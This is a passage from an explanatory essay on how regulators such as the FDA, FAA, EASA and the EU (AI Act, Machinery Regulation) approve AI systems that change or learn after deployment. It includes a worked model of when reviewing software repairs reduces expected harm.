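The developer's plan has to describe specific changes, because the FDA could not know what it was approving from a goal such as "improve accuracy as data become available". A plan can't cover a change to the device's intended use, such as turning a detector of breast tumours into one for lung disease. If a retrained model fails the acceptance criteria, the developer can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission.

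Caption Guidance, software that helps a nurse or another user take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a device with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the change in the law, and later cited its use of such a plan. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol that identifies the size of change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also give the measurements, acceptance criteria and methods that the developer will use to test changes.

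A plan of this kind can fail in ways that a single approval can't. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing the tests by luck. If the developer tries 20 unsafe candidates on independent sets of test data and releases the first to pass, it has a 64 percent chance of releasing an unsafe model. If it reuses the same test data, engineers may gradually fit the model to the test. The FDA's guidance therefore covers keeping test data separate from development.

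Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the original version detects 92 percent of tumours and the plan allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the last. After ten updates, the device could detect only 82 percent, even though every update complied with the plan. Comparing each new version with the one the FDA originally assessed would prevent this.

The FDA allows software, as well as engineers, to make planned modifications. The developer must state which changes are automatic and whether a change will reach every device or only some, such as those at one hospital. A continuously adapting device could in principle have a plan for its modifications, but it would need to run the plan's tests on itself.

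Those tests need enough cases with known outcomes. By the 3/n bound, a tumour detector must find about 60 tumours in a row before the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent. A clinic that confirms one tumour a week would need more than a year to test one version. If the model changed after every patient, each version would be replaced before its test was finished.

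The EU's AI Act allows something similar. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial as long as the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

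The Act applies this exemption directly to learning in operation, whereas the FDA's plans mostly suit a series of engineered releases. But the Act prescribes less of the method. The provider must describe the predetermined changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but the article itself doesn't specify retraining procedures or acceptance criteria. An assessor who accepted a vague description could exempt a very wide range of later behaviour.

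These duties have also been delayed. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act and the EU's main aviation regulation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

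### Approving a system that changes itself

The FAA gives several reasons for treating learning AI separately. Aviation regulators hold designers responsible for their products, but a designer directly controls an algorithm only while it stays fixed. If it changes in operation, nobody can qualify each version, so the designer has to assure the learning process instead. The system may also learn something that is wrong, or true only in the conditions where it learned it, and so become less safe than it was at approval.

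In 2024, the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned AI within three to five years. It expected learning AI to stay in early research for more than three years and gave it lower priority. It also suggested that learning AI might need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification.

Recurrent certification would suit a system that changes slowly. But if an aircraft's neural network changed its weights every day, an annual test would examine only one of that year's 365 versions. Monitoring covers every version, but it detects a bad one only after the aircraft has begun to use it.

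An applicant could instead ask the regulator to approve the limits around the learner, as in the Simplex architecture. The FAA plans research on a similar arrangement for learned AI, and asks why the backup system isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. A designer would have to show that the learning controller performs enough better than the backup to justify the extra complexity, and that the guarantee holds when the backup takes over.

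The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has not published a way to approve systems that learn in operation either. It published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they include supervised and unsupervised learning. 120mAGL, a drone blog, says the exclusions include online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA's summary mentions neither exclusion, so the blog is weak evidence for them.

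The rules are not final. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA also publishes a concept paper that gives developers guidance before formal rules exist. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can operate with little or no human supervision. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation, and none of these additions necessarily involves it. Engineers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then fix its weights, and software that never changes can fly an aircraft without a pilot.

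At a September conference, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask how a developer will detect deteriorating performance and changes in data after deployment. A developer with a fixed model could answer with monitoring and new releases. For a model that changes itself, the authority would also need to know which changes the software may make and what prevents harmful ones.

EU law does address part of that problem. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires its developers to eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible. In these loops, the system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. The clinical model described earlier could create such a loop if its successor learned from patients the model had helped to save. The article does not set a test for deciding whether a particular update is safe.

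EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section includes the duty to control feedback loops (Article 15), so aviation rules have to take account of it. The exemption for predetermined changes is in Article 43, outside that section, so aviation rules do not automatically include it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, is more concrete about what a machine may learn. It covers safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A manufacturer can't certify these functions without a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU government has designated to assess products. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also include hazards that could arise when the machine's behaviour develops as intended.

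The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions beforehand. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. The machine must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. For example, if the risk assessment shows that a robot arm has to stop when someone comes within one metre, the arm could learn to stop at 1.5 metres in a factory where people tend to move quickly, but not at half a metre.

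This resembles projection in an adaptive flight controller, where the gain can move only within a set that engineers have checked. Such a limit works well for a distance or a speed. For a network that recognises people, the equivalent would be something like "never becomes worse at recognising a person", which is much harder to enforce. The regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term includes a network that learned before sale and has not changed since.

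Regulators have approved some systems that adapt. In May 2023, the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin-dosing system that starts from the patient's weight and then adjusts its doses to that patient. It adapts a narrow function using frequent glucose readings, so its clearance is not a precedent for a vehicle that modifies its own perception network.

### Known faults and slow approval

The usual objection to reassessing every change is that it leaves known faults in use for longer. Even after engineers have found and fixed a dangerous error, the vehicle keeps making it until the review is finished. A company may also save up repairs to avoid repeated reviews, or look less hard for problems that are expensive to correct. The FAA acknowledges part of this objection when it says that the need for safety assurance limits how often a developer can update learned AI.

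The reply is that a repair can introduce a worse fault. Whether a review is worth the delay depends on both risks. Suppose the known fault causes a harmful events a day across the fleet and the review takes D days. Without a review, there is a probability p that the update introduces a new fault, which causes b harmful events a day for the T days it takes engineers to notice and remove it. If the review catches a share c of such faults, it reduces the expected harm when

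pcbT > aD

Suppose the old fault causes one harmful event every ten days. One update in 20 is bad, and a bad update causes one event a day for 20 days. The review catches 80 percent of bad updates.

| Policy | Harm from the old fault during review | Expected harm from a bad update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five-day review | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 30-day review | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
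| 30-day review, with restrictions that prevent 90 percent of the old fault's harm | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, a review helps if it takes less than eight days. The objection therefore holds for a slow review of a serious fault when people have no other protection, but it doesn't justify releasing every repair immediately. The last row shows that a temporary restriction can make even a slow review worthwhile. A restriction is only a partial answer, though, because it costs the operator money and may leave passengers or patients without a service they need.

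A staged release also delays the repair for most vehicles. If only 5 percent of vehicles receive the repair during the first 20 days, the old fault can be expected to cause 1.9 harmful events in the rest. Developers should therefore be able to move faster when the known fault is severe and the repair is small.

Regulators can shorten the wait for a repair, without dropping any tests, by approving a range of changes in advance. They then decide which tests are adequate, the slowest step, before anyone finds a fault. This works for foreseeable repairs, such as adding images of icy roads to the training data. It doesn't help when a fault requires a redesigned planner or a new kind of sensor, because the approved range won't include those changes.

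The FDA also does not usually require a new submission for a software change that only restores a device to its cleared specification. Engineers can often use this exemption to fix an ordinary programming error, but seldom to fix a learned model. If a device's cleared specification is to detect 92 percent of tumours, one missed tumour doesn't put it outside that specification, so retraining it to find similar tumours is a new change rather than a restoration.

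Removing the approval step does not guarantee a quick repair. Waymo needed no federal approval for its school-bus update, but most of the delay came before the company decided to release a fix, and violations continued afterwards. We cannot tell from this case whether a regulator's review would have found the remaining problems or only added to the delay.

A regulator could estimate p and c for a particular type of system from its records of updates that reviewers rejected or developers later withdrew. It would need to count the faults that reviewers missed as well as those they caught. Otherwise, if reviewers rarely found faults, the regulator could not tell whether the updates were good or the reviewers were checking for the wrong things.
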